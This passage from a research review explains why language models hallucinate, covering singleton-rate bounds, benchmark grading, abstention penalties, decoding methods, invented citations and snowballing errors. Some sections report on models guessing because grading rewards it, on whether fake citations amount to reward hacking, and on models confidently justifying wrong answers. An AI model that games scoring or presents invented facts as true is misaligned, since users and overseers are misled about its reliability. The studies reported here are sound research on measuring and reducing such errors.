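This is a weak form of calibration. A model that gave every text the same probability would have δ = 0 without having learned anything. It also differs from honesty about what the model can answer, because it compares the model with the corpus. Suppose every text in the corpus that mentions a certain birthday goes on to state the date, but a model always writes "I don't know" instead. The model makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on a reply the corpus never uses, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid the errors the theorem predicts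 by abstaining, but this raises its loss. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues therefore expect well-behaved post-trained models to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

Measurements of real models mostly concern a related property, calibration, which is how closely the probability a model gives to an answer matches how often that answer is right. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show a close match on multiple-choice questions for the base model and a much worse one after reinforcement learning. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares successive post-training stages of four small open models. Overconfidence, the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, was about 9 percentage points higher after training on preferences than after the earlier training on demonstrations. Some of this overconfidence may be superficial. Moon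 cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback no longer looked miscalibrated once researchers adjusted a single setting that controls how sharply probabilities favour the top answer.

### Facts that appear only once

To turn the reduction into a number, Kalai and colleagues consider facts with no pattern behind them. Let c be a question, such as a named person's birthday. Its one correct answer is drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question, and E_c is the set of wrong ones. The corpus contains N examples, each of which pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the share of those N examples whose question receives an answer exactly once in the corpus. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

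err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and the numerator is 2 because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for luck in which facts the corpus included.

Take a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates for each person and a δ of 0.01:

| Term | N = 100 million | N = 1 million |
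|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Valid replies among wrong dates | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Allowance for luck | −0.015 | −0.118 |
| Miscalibration | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Minimum error rate | 0.170 | 0.067 |

N is the number of examples of this kind, such as statements of somebody's birthday, not the number of tokens. The smaller corpus has a lower minimum only because the guarantee is looser. With 100,000 examples, the allowance for luck alone is 0.33, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A model trained on that many examples would presumably do no better than one trained on more.

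The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often new statements will concern facts missing from the sample, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a large sample concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about a fifth of further statements from the same source will concern people whose birthday never appears in the sample. The training data contain no information about those dates, so the proof can treat each right answer as if it were drawn at random after training. On average, no classifier can beat chance on such questions, and the reduction shows that this failure leads to generation errors.

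The theorem therefore guarantees errors about facts missing from the corpus, and the facts that appear once provide an estimate of how many are missing. The usual summary, that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once, is easy to misread on this point. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that remembers every date it has seen, even once, and guesses at random about everybody else. With the figures in the table and 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20%. Actual models fail to learn many facts they see only once, so a calibrated one should do worse than this.

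### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's error rate assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training distribution. People who ask mainly about obscure subjects should expect more errors, and those who ask about celebrities fewer. The rate also assumes that answers are sampled from the model's own probabilities, and other decoding rules can change it.

The independence assumption excludes many facts. A birth year, for example, is partly predictable from a person's name or career, so a model can do better than random guessing even about someone absent from its training data. The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, though Kalai and colleagues expect errors to be more common when several wordings are possible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala, first connected singletons to hallucination. According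 to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), that paper instead defines statements by their meaning, so paraphrases count as the same statement.

The proof applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, including one that generates whole documents at once. It does not depend on tokens or on the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

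Models also make errors that don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the first model's failure to a poor fit between the model and the task. In another of their examples, a user asks a model to decrypt a message without the key. If the encryption is secure, a calibrated model will almost always answer wrongly, however much text it was trained on.

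### Tests on corpora with a known share of rare facts

It is hard to count how many facts appear only once in a web-scale corpus, so researchers have tested the relationship on corpora they built themselves. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They took records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each record appeared. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

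That is below the singleton rate, which the bound allows when miscalibration is large. Miscalibration did rise with the share of once-seen facts. The trend fits the theorem, but a bigram model uses only the previous item, so it can also produce a false record by joining the start of one film's record to the end of another's. Some of its errors may therefore come from the model's crudeness rather than missing facts. Miao and Kearns found that the exact numerical relationship varied a lot between kinds of model, and they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

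The researchers then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies and tried to reduce errors by deliberately making the models miscalibrated. In one run with T5-Small, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The rate of false statements in freely generated text fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions about particular people hardly changed.

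This supports the theorem's claim that a model can trade calibration for fewer errors, but repetition would help a user less than the 40% suggests. It moved probability towards facts the model had already learned well, so the model wrote about those more often. It didn't teach the model the birthdays of people it had failed to learn about. The result also depended on the type of model. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of most chatbots, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the experiments test, reviewed the published version of the paper.

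### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training can remove some of a base model's errors, including popular misconceptions it copied from the corpus. It can also teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading models discourages such answers.

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. An answer's average score therefore equals its probability of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded in this way. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies out of ten, but its instructions could still give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

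Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, can mislead somebody choosing between models. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of the questions and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

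Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the best response changes as follows:

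| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.) Giving t points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive.

The 2026 paper tested this second version on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at the thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The safeguard described earlier, which requires two consistent answers before responding, had lowered their ordinary accuracy but improved all their scores under the stated penalties. With no penalty, the researchers changed the procedure so that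 the model picked the better of its two answers, and this also improved their scores.

The arithmetic in the argument about grading is sound, but it is harder to establish the causal claim that developers' pursuit of benchmark scores is a main reason released models still guess. Counting benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of any model's guessing it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and an incentive to answer, but don't separate the two empirically. To separate them, the study compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model should be about equally unable to retrieve an answer in either case, but the honest reply differs.

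### Incentives or architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer is built to continue text coherently and can't detect when it lacks the relevant facts. Where its training data are sparse, it fills the gap with something plausible. In their view, rewards can change the style of its answers but can't give it this missing ability, so only an outside system can stop false answers.

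The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Half of Kalai and colleagues' argument is that base models will produce errors even when the corpus is perfect and nobody rewards guessing. They deny only that this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished system, since a model can abstain. The two sides still dispute whether training can get a model to abstain in the right places.

The rebuttal's strongest claim is that nothing in the objective "demands or even permits" a transformer to track truth. The loss contains no term for truth, so it is defensible to say that the objective doesn't demand this. But the objective does permit it, if tracking truth means producing true statements because training favoured them. On an error-free corpus, the predictor with the lowest possible loss matches p exactly and never produces a falsehood, though training can fall well short of that ideal.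 Othello-GPT also lowered its loss by representing the actual state of the board.

Ackermann and Emanuilov could be making the narrower claim that a model can't check a statement against anything outside its text. That is true of a model working alone, but the limit comes from the information it receives. A model with a different architecture or loss would have the same limit if it received only the same text.

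They also say that a transformer can't withhold an answer because it must always produce a continuation, but "I don't know" is a continuation. They grant that a model can learn to write it, but say it will do so only in contexts that resemble earlier abstentions, with no internal signal of ignorance to guide it. There is evidence that such a signal exists. Moon cites one study in which models' confidence predicted when they abstained and, in one model, helped cause the abstention. Another study Moon cites found information about errors in models' internal activity.

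Ackermann and Emanuilov's own evidence comes from an earlier experiment, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). The oracle is a separate program that checks each proposed answer against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, it let no false answers through. Fine-tuned models without the oracle reached an abstention precision of 56.7%, compared with 100% with it.

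The experiment shows that a complete database can stop false answers to the questions it covers. It doesn't rule out other ways to reduce them, and the paper allows that other architectures might work. It also doesn't test the incentive theory, since prompting a model to abstain or fine-tuning it differs from training it under a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues would expect the oracle to succeed, because they describe a similar system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know".

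### Whether models follow the incentives they are given

If a model can act on its own chance of being right, a stated penalty for wrong answers should change which questions it answers. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should increase it.

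Moon then gave the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, so that they no longer had to judge their own answers, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the models averaged 0.04. So at least part of their failure was in applying the rule, even with the probability supplied.

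These results fit Ackermann and Emanuilov's description of abstention as a response to wording, but fit less well with the claim that the model has no usable information about its own errors. Moon also asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and compared them with the threshold using a simple rule outside the model. At a threshold of 0.5, this method scored better than the "I abstain" instruction. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to a set with more obscure subjects, the method scored worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75.

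Larger models, like the four in the 2026 case study, respond more to a stated confidence threshold, though not always sensibly. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though it was told to answer whenever it had more than a 10% chance of being right. The form of the incentive may also matter. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026) stated rewards in the prompt, without retraining the model, and found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

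Experiments that change the reward during training test the incentive theory better than prompting does, because a prompt can only bring out what earlier training has made possible. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that incentives affect only the style of an answer.

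Getting one model to adapt to any stated penalty has proved harder. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on decisions at two thresholds, and the model didn't follow other thresholds consistently. Adding one line to the prompt also made it stop abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but it failed a test Moon had specified in advance. In earlier work that Moon cites, a single model trained to adjust to different penalties responded only weakly, while models each trained for one penalty did well when the penalty was high. Training for a fixed penalty therefore looks more dependable so far, but the developer has to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers before knowing who will ask the question.

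## Checking what decoding and genre do to the facts

Kalai and colleagues derive their lower bound for answers sampled from the model's own probabilities, but many systems adjust those probabilities before choosing a token. The same model can answer a question correctly every time under one decoding rule and incorrectly most of the time under another.

### The same probabilities under different rules

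Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while plain sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. At temperature T, the rule picks token i with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely token, and greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches 0. Nucleus sampling instead samples only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold.

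Suppose a question has one true answer and several plausible false ones, each a single token. In the first case, the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.3 and each of seven false answers 0.1. In the second, the true answer still has 0.3, but one popular error has 0.4 and three other errors have 0.1 each. With these invented numbers, each rule produces the true answer this often:

| Decoding rule | Seven scattered errors | One popular error |
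|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 56% | 32% |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 30% | 30% |
| Temperature 2 | 20% | 26% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.5 | 60% | 43% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so in the first case the true answer gets 0.09 / (0.09 + 7 × 0.01), or about 56%.

In the first case, falsehoods have 70% of the probability, but greedy decoding always gives the true answer because no single falsehood is as likely as the truth. Errors that can take many forms tend to split their probability in this way. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, considers a corpus in which half the answers to a problem are correct and the errors are spread evenly over N forms. A model that copies those frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. The right answer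 is therefore more likely than any single wrong one whenever N is at least two, even though the model has no bias toward truth.

In the second case the errors concentrate on one answer, as they do with a popular misconception. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the true answer slightly more likely, because it suppresses the three rare errors. Lowering it further favours the popular error, and at 0.25 the true answer's probability falls to 24%. Nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.5 removes the rare errors, but the output is still a random choice between the true answer and the popular error.

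All these rules use only the probabilities. If the answer at 0.4 were true and the one at 0.3 false, every rule would behave as before, but greedy decoding would now be right every time. Decoding can therefore output a fact the model already ranks highly, but it can't add a fact the model lacks. If a model gives all 365 possible birthdays the same probability, no decoding rule can do better than chance.

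Answers of more than one token complicate the first case. Suppose the true answer is July 3, four of the seven false dates fall in September, and the other three fall in three other months. The first token is "September" with a probability of 0.4 or "July" with 0.3. Greedy decoding picks "September" and so produces a false date, although each complete false date has a probability of only 0.1. Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and compares their total probabilities, would find July 3 even if it kept only two.

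### Filling the slots in a reference

The model's probabilities depend on the kind of text it is writing. Genre fit means having the parts, tone and level of detail that readers expect of that kind of text. A scholarly reference has authors, a year, a title and usually an identifier, such as a DOI or a number in the medical database PubMed. In the corpus, the label "DOI:" almost always comes before an identifier and almost never before "I don't know". Next-token training therefore favours something shaped like an identifier, whether or not the model has learned the right one. Similarly, Zucchet and colleagues' models put dates where dates belonged before they could match them to people. Reynolds notes that a citation produced this way may still be right, but that the way it was produced gives little reason to think so.

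Some parts of a reference are easier to get right than others. A journal's name recurs in thousands of references, while the title of an obscure article may appear in only a few. In an early test, Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises that test and reports that the invented references always attributed nonexistent articles to real journals.

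Topaz, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test in April and July 2026 (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full without web search. They then looked for each title in four bibliographic indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026, and individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Fifty of the passages had originally carried an invented reference, so some of them may have had no obvious paper to name. The prompt also asked for every field of the reference, which may have led to more inventions than ordinary use would.

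The models rarely reproduced the invented references that had appeared in print. They usually produced new ones, so copying existing errors probably explains few of these failures.

When a model did name a real paper and give a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the coauthors were inventions. One possible reason is that papers often mention earlier work by first author and year and spell out the coauthors only in the reference list, so the corpus repeats the coauthors less. Models that were about equally good at naming real papers could differ widely on the authors:

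| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Author list right, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Some identifiers were also wrong. One model paired the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with wrong details. The second kind is easier to miss because a search for the title finds a real paper.

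Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention in the biomedical test, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were invented. A model can evidently decline instead of inventing, but only one other model declined more than 3% of the requests.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references on topics in four academic fields and collected 69,557 citations. The share with no match in three databases ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A check of 75 unmatched citations found that 8 were real, so the true fabrication rates are probably a little lower. Naser then gave the models the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation.

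Naser concludes that the prompt induces the fabrication. That fits the genre explanation, since an ordinary account of a topic doesn't need a reference list. But Naser counted only citations in the unprompted answers, so those answers could have contained other false statements.

All ten models also invented references more often when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones, with average rates of 74.1% and 55.0% respectively. Both averages are well above the 42% rate for all citations combined, so they may cover only some of the prompts. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size, and it is the direction one would expect if models learn frequently cited works best.

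Other tests also found wide variation. *GhostCite* (2026) compared 13 models and found that the share of invalid citations ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. Searching before answering can help a lot. In *MagTrace* (2026), a study of the literature on magnetic materials, the cited paper's abstract contradicted the claim for 17% of citations written from memory and 5% of those written after a single search.

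Evidence on the newest models comes from a related task. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to write ten web addresses from memory for each of 5,000 searches. Between 38% and 61% of each model's addresses appeared in a pool of 349 million that users had clicked. Some of the rest may be real pages that nobody in the data had visited, so these figures don't show how many addresses the models invented.

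People also publish invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references are always hard to find, so the researchers measured the share of untraceable titles before language models were widely used and attributed the later excess over that baseline to the models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for the social sciences. If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

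The real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Models seem to fill in author names that appear often. Reviewers missed most of the invented references. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their invented references remained in the published version.

### How an early error shapes the rest of a text

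Once a token is in the text, the probability of every later token depends on it. If a model has answered "No" when asked whether 9677 is prime, the natural continuation is to give its factors. But 9677 is prime, so any factors the model gives will be wrong. The model could correct itself instead, but answers that contradict their first word are less common in ordinary writing.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models started their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6%, and both always justified their wrong answers.

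GPT-4, for example, supported its claim that 9677 is not prime by stating that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. In a separate chat, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. When the researchers checked the models' other false justifications in this way, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain most of these claims. But the correct reply to every check was "no", so a general tendency to say no would also have raised both figures.

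Error rates at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 were about as high as under greedy decoding. The researchers argue that nucleus sampling would not help either, since it only narrows the choice of first token. They thought beam search might help, because it can keep a candidate text that doesn't commit to the wrong answer, but OpenAI's interface didn't offer it.

Telling the models to think step by step worked much better. It eliminated the errors on senators and reduced them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, so they don't commit to a yes or no in the first token. But a mistake in the reasoning can still lead to others. ChatGPT miscounted the flights out of one city, for example, and then listed a flight that didn't exist.

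Errors can accumulate more in longer answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long factual answers from open models with their reasoning modes switched off. Claude used web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, and this ratio rose with model size.

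Larger models made unsupported claims less often, whether the previous claim was supported or not. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Multiplying these figures by Chakrabarti's ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 80% to about 50%. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but the ratio makes their performance look worse than it was, because it rose only as a result of the smaller improvement after an unsupported claim.

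A run of errors can also mean that the answer has reached a difficult part of the topic. Chakrabarti partly controls for this by comparing claims within answers that contain both supported and unsupported ones. A more direct experiment used a stronger model as a reference to change the token probabilities at risky points. This reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. But the stronger model also supplies information the first model may lack, and Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve. In addition, no person had checked a sample of Claude's labels.

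### Decoding methods meant to raise accuracy

The simplest way to favour a model's best-supported answer is to lower the temperature or narrow the nucleus. Chakrabarti cites earlier work in which these settings made output more factually accurate but less varied. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical results on a similar trade-off, which show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

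Other methods use more than the model's final probabilities, so they can sometimes get the second worked case right. The best known is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers". A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read provisional probabilities from an earlier layer as well as the last. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) observed in *DoLa* that predictions of names and dates often keep changing in the later layers, while predictions of easy words settle sooner. DoLa therefore favours tokens whose probability has grown between an earlier layer and the last.

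DoLa's example asks for the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible answer at every layer, while the probability of "Olympia" grows in the later ones. To use invented numbers, suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.4 at both an early layer and the final one, and "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.3. Greedy decoding picks "Seattle". DoLa divides each final probability by the earlier one, which gives 1 for "Seattle" and 6 for "Olympia", so it picks "Olympia". It first discards tokens with a very low final probability, since they could otherwise have huge ratios. A false answer whose probability grew in the later layers would get the same boost.

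Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people answer with a common misconception. A combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 26.9% to 40.8% for Meta's LLaMA-7B and from 34.8% to 49.2% for LLaMA-65B. DoLa also made the models more likely to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition.

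Contrastive decoding, an older method, compares the model with a smaller one instead of with its own earlier layers. In the same tests it raised LLaMA-33B's truthful answers from 62.5% to 81.5%, but the share of questions the model declined to answer also rose, from 38.1% to 62.7%. This benchmark counts a refusal as truthful, so much of the gain may have come from refusals. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found the same trade-off in Llama 3. As Sun strengthened the contrast, truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%.

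Later tests of DoLa gave mixed results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, ran it on newer open models. The combined score on TruthfulQA rose by 13 to 14 points for Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, but fell by nearly 8 for GLM-4. In long answers, DoLa changed the share of true claims by less than one point for all four models. For Llama 3.1, it lowered a measure of how many true facts the answers contained from 92 to 84. The researchers' own method, which learns when to apply the contrast, did better than DoLa on most of the measures.

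Sun found no benefit from DoLa on a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. The best of seven settings scored 58% on a sample of 100 questions, compared with 59% for greedy decoding. The sample was too small to detect a small effect, and Sun had to rewrite DoLa for this model. Sun also tested a small trained add-on that adjusts token probabilities. It seemed to gain 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with the benchmark, but under stricter conditions it lost 2 points, a loss that could be due to chance.

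The starting scores may explain much of the disagreement. DoLa helped the three models that began at 28–38% on TruthfulQA but not the two that began at 56–59%. Sun suggests that post-training had already produced most of the improvement such methods can offer. The newer models all date from 2024. Outside researchers can't test DoLa on closed systems such as GPT-6 Astra because it needs access to a model's internal layers.

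Asking for reasoning before the answer raised Llama 3's score in Sun's tests from 61% to 73%, more than any of the token-level methods. The effect depended on the model and the questions. Qwen2.5 gained 16 points on a test of general knowledge but nothing on TruthfulQA. Asking for reasoning isn't strictly a decoding rule, because the reasoning becomes part of the text that the model uses to predict its answer and so can change which answer is most likely.

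## Measuring command of language and command of facts separately

A model can cite a nonexistent paper in flawless English and with correct bibliographic formatting, so its command of language and its command of facts have to be measured separately. Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal from functional competence partly to stop people inferring one from the other. People who read fluent text tend to assume that whatever produced it can think. Others see a model make a factual blunder and conclude that it must be a poor model of language. Both groups are treating language and thought as a single ability.

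### Where language ends and knowledge begins

Formal competence includes knowing which strings could be words (English could have "blick" but not "bnick"), how parts of words combine, what words mean and how they form sentences. Functional competence includes formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning. Facts fall under world knowledge, so a low functional score may reflect poor arithmetic rather than gaps in factual knowledge.

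The boundary between formal and functional competence divides what people ordinarily call meaning. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal and general knowledge about things as functional, so knowing what "pumpkin" means is formal, while knowing that pumpkins are usually orange is functional. Some cases could be classed either way. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, class completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower" as a formal task, but someone who answered "gem" might be wrong about roses as well as about the word.

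The distinction comes from research on people. In brain scans, a network of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or listen to music. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia can speak but have trouble with facts such as the colour of pumpkins, even when the test uses pictures.

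Hanna and colleagues describe this account as somewhat controversial. They cite Murphy and Woolnough, who criticise its reliance on which brain regions respond in scans, and Forkel and Hagoort, who question whether formal and functional language use can be separated. These objections affect the definition as well as the evidence, because Mahowald and colleagues also define formal competence as the computations in the human language network. The division between tasks doesn't depend on the anatomy, though. In *Large Language Models*, Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) find it useful whether or not one accepts its neural basis.

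### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one element, which makes one of them ungrammatical. BLiMP, the standard English collection, has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns. One pair is "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. As *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains, BLiMP includes only pairs for which people largely agree on the grammatical sentence.

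By 2023, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86% on BLiMP, compared with 89% for people. Newer tests therefore cover other languages and harder constructions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses subject–verb agreement only as a control, because current models handle it well.

*BLiMPPI* (October 2026) tests polarity items, which are words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context. It compares its results with those of an earlier test of agreement. The table gives the percentage of pairs that four models got right in two languages.

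| Model | Dutch, agreement | Dutch, polarity | Slovak, agreement | Slovak, polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish 1GB | 97.3 | 86.6 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 97.6 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| OLMo 32B | 90.8 | 68.7 | 77.2 | 50.3 |
| Llama 70B | 97.7 | 94.9 | 91.8 | 84.4 |

Goldfish, a small model trained on about a gigabyte of text in a single language, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama on both Slovak tests. A similar result seems unlikely on a test of obscure facts, where model size has mattered so much. OLMo 32B did no better than chance on Slovak polarity items, presumably because it was trained on little Slovak.

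Formal competence is itself uneven. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French, found that models had mastered frequent, regular rules but consistently failed on items that depend on word meaning. Instruction tuning sometimes made their grammar worse. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of BLiMP scores from 25 papers, warns that averaging scores across such patterns can hide differences in difficulty.

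A more basic objection is that a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how plausible its content is. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, therefore examined the internal representations of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the average representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as a direction. They then tested whether a new sentence's position along that direction could be used to predict whether it was grammatical.

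The probe performed well above the level it reached with shuffled labels. A direction fitted to one kind of error also worked on many others and, to some degree, in other languages. Plausibility and the other properties tested couldn't fully explain the result. These results make it less likely that minimal-pair scores reflect only familiar wording, although a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Other researchers have used the same kind of probe to look for internal signals of truth.

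Testing a model on minimal pairs requires its probabilities, which the developers of closed systems often don't provide. Researchers can instead ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, but Li and Kim cite evidence that this underestimates its command of grammar. The best current grammar scores therefore come mostly from open models, while the best scores for facts come from closed ones.

### Testing recall when a model can decline to answer

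Scores on short-answer tests of recall, such as SimpleQA, depend heavily on how the test treats abstention.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. In the October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

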